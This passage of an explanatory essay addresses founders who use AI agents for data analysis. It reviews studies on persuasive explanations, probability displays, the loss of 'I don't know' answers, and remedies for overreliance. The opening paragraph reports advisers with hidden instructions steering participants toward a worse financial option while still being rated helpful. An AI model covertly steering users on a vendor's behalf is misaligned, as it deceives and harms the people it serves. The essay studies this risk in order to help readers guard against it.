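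A vendor could also choose a preference that serves its own interests. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people chose among four options, one designed to be the best. In financial decisions, advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 points, and between 79% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful. The researchers could measure the harm because they knew which option was best, but someone choosing between two defensible methods would have no such evidence that the adviser had steered them.

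### More persuasive reasons

Agents explain their output in prose, and two laboratory studies from 2026 tested how such explanations affect people on tasks with a right answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich et al.) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

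Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI most often when the explanation was neutral, and only that group differed significantly from those who saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive version was probably less effective because it contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Founders may therefore have more reason to worry about an agent that sounds neutral than one that sounds like a salesman.

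The extra reliance was largely on wrong predictions, so it didn't improve accuracy. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation outperformed the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, though that difference could be due to chance. The explanations raised reliance even though participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that founders rarely get.

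### An explanation or a probability

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations with probabilities. An earlier version claimed there was a general "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations persuade people without improving their decisions. The revised version drops that claim because the results differed between two kinds of task.

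One task used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing picture in a grid of shapes. The other used written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Each group had 20 university students. They answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

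| Task and what people saw | Agreed with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
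| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected 30 of the 80 wrong answers they faced, compared with 13 of 80 for people shown explanations. But in the revised analysis, the differences in recovery among the four kinds of AI support (the answer alone, a heatmap, explanations and probabilities) fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

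The logic questions gave the opposite result. People who had the AI's explanation were right 72.5% of the time, more often than every other group and the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery on this task, which looks like a copying error. The accuracy advantage is better supported than the error recovery result because separate comparisons with each of the other groups also show it.

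A likely reason is that readers can check a written argument against a written question. If an explanation claims that "all managers attended", they can look for that sentence in the question. To check a description of rotating triangles, they have to turn the words back into shapes. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can verify the answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that the models, the explanations and the quality of the probabilities differed between tasks, so the study can't isolate the cause.

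An agent's report contains both factual claims and opinions. The reader can easily check "I removed 212 duplicate orders" if the agent lists them. "Comparing changes over time is more credible here" is an opinion, and a clear explanation may help the reader understand that method without showing that the alternative would be worse.

### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes a firm has too little data to answer its question. A company with 40 customers can't learn much about which advert works, but an agent will usually produce an answer anyway. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how the availability of such answers affects people.

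The questions concerned small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that following its answers wouldn't be a sensible way to save effort.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when there were no stakes, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI in the one experiment that measured it without stakes. Guessing more often would not by itself have reduced the number of right answers, so the AI must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

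Financial incentives helped a little in three experiments, where some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | No AI, money at stake | AI | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, rule stated once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| AI on request, rule repeated | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| AI shown automatically, rule repeated | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

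The table shows how often people declined to answer. With AI, reminders of the payment rule raised the share by about six percentage points, but it stayed more than 30 points below the level without AI. The money also made people consult the AI less and raised their accuracy, for example from 11% to 16% in the middle row. But they would have done better to say "I don't know". Based on that row, the average participant lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

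The AI was almost totally unreliable, so this is an extreme case. People might decline even less often with a better model, but they would also have less reason to, and newer models got most of these questions right. The result applies best to questions that the data can't answer, where a better model may be no more accurate but still give confident answers. A founder has far more than 10 cents at stake, but the consequences of a mistake often appear months later, and nothing on the screen shows her what she could lose when she accepts the answer.

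### Which remedies have evidence

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) suggested that people in human-AI teams decide before seeing the AI's answer. Experiments since then have supported this for simple recommendations, but no one has properly tested it on an agent's judgement calls. The trial with the coding agent didn't require anyone to commit first, and many of those who had taken a side gave it up. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered a puzzle before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from their own, 82% of those with the lowest confidence adopted it, compared with 36% of those with the highest. Answering first may therefore do little for people who aren't confident in their answer.

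A founder can still write down what she wants to know before she opens the agent, and this also limits what the agent can choose. The coffee seller could specify "the effect of a free sample on revenue over six months, counting every customer who received one". *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave an agent data on an exposure and a disease, and framed the question so that it either matched or contradicted what the agent would expect. The framing changed how often the agent reached a given conclusion by 88 percentage points. This difference fell to 72 points when the agent was told exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it was also told which measurements came after the exposure and so might be results of it. More than half of the framing effect therefore remained, and this evidence concerns the agent's behaviour.

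Another remedy is to have the agent make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose both but did not test them. The nearest evidence comes from two other 2026 studies, which showed people the decisions an agent had made without being asked to. According to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, people then deferred to the agent less and considered more alternatives, but needed more time or mental effort. Neither study used a coding agent or real stakes. Giving reasons on both sides might also just leave people choosing between two fluent arguments. The same doubt applies to the MIT Solve researchers' similar proposal.

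A direct test of showing people the AI's probability for its answer had mixed results. A probability is calibrated if answers marked "80%" are right 80% of the time. On the logic questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why showing them worked so badly. On the puzzles, accepting the AI's answer when its first choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeping the person's answer, would have given the right answer 69.5% of the time. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so the rule needs a new test.

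A probability is also of little use when both options are defensible, because neither is the single right answer. The agent could instead show how much the choice changes the result. Four decisions with two options each make 16 possible analyses, which an agent can run in minutes. If 15 of them show that the free samples pay for themselves, the founder needn't worry about the method. If only eight do, she should find out which decision changes the result and make that one herself. The trial didn't test this display, which covers only the alternatives somebody thought to include.

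General warnings are easier to provide. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compares several ways of improving people's use of language models. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, the results favoured a disclaimer that stays on the screen, while other measures reduced overreliance but slowed people down. However, the tasks had right answers, and a founder who reads that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't learn from it that she has a choice of method.

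Expertise helps more clearly with an agent's mistakes than with judgement calls. An expert can recognise broken code, but there is no error to find when choosing between two sound methods. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the results, but finished less. In the trial with the farming cooperative, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

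A founder without those skills can pay a statistician to spend an hour reviewing the list of decisions, which is probably more useful than having them read the code. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) recommends knowing which methods and files the agent used and whether someone can reproduce the result. Running the same agent again is a reasonable way to test reproducibility, but it is a poor check on the agent's choices because it will probably make the same ones.

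The request also needs care. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who tells an agent to "find me something interesting". The agent then uses the same data to choose a pattern and to test it, so passing the usual test is weaker evidence than it seems. If it tries 20 unrelated patterns in data that contain only noise, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 5% test. The coffee seller could keep the last six months of orders out of the folder, then check whether the pattern also holds in those orders. If she has few customers, six months of orders may be too little data to tell, in which case she doesn't yet know the answer to her question.
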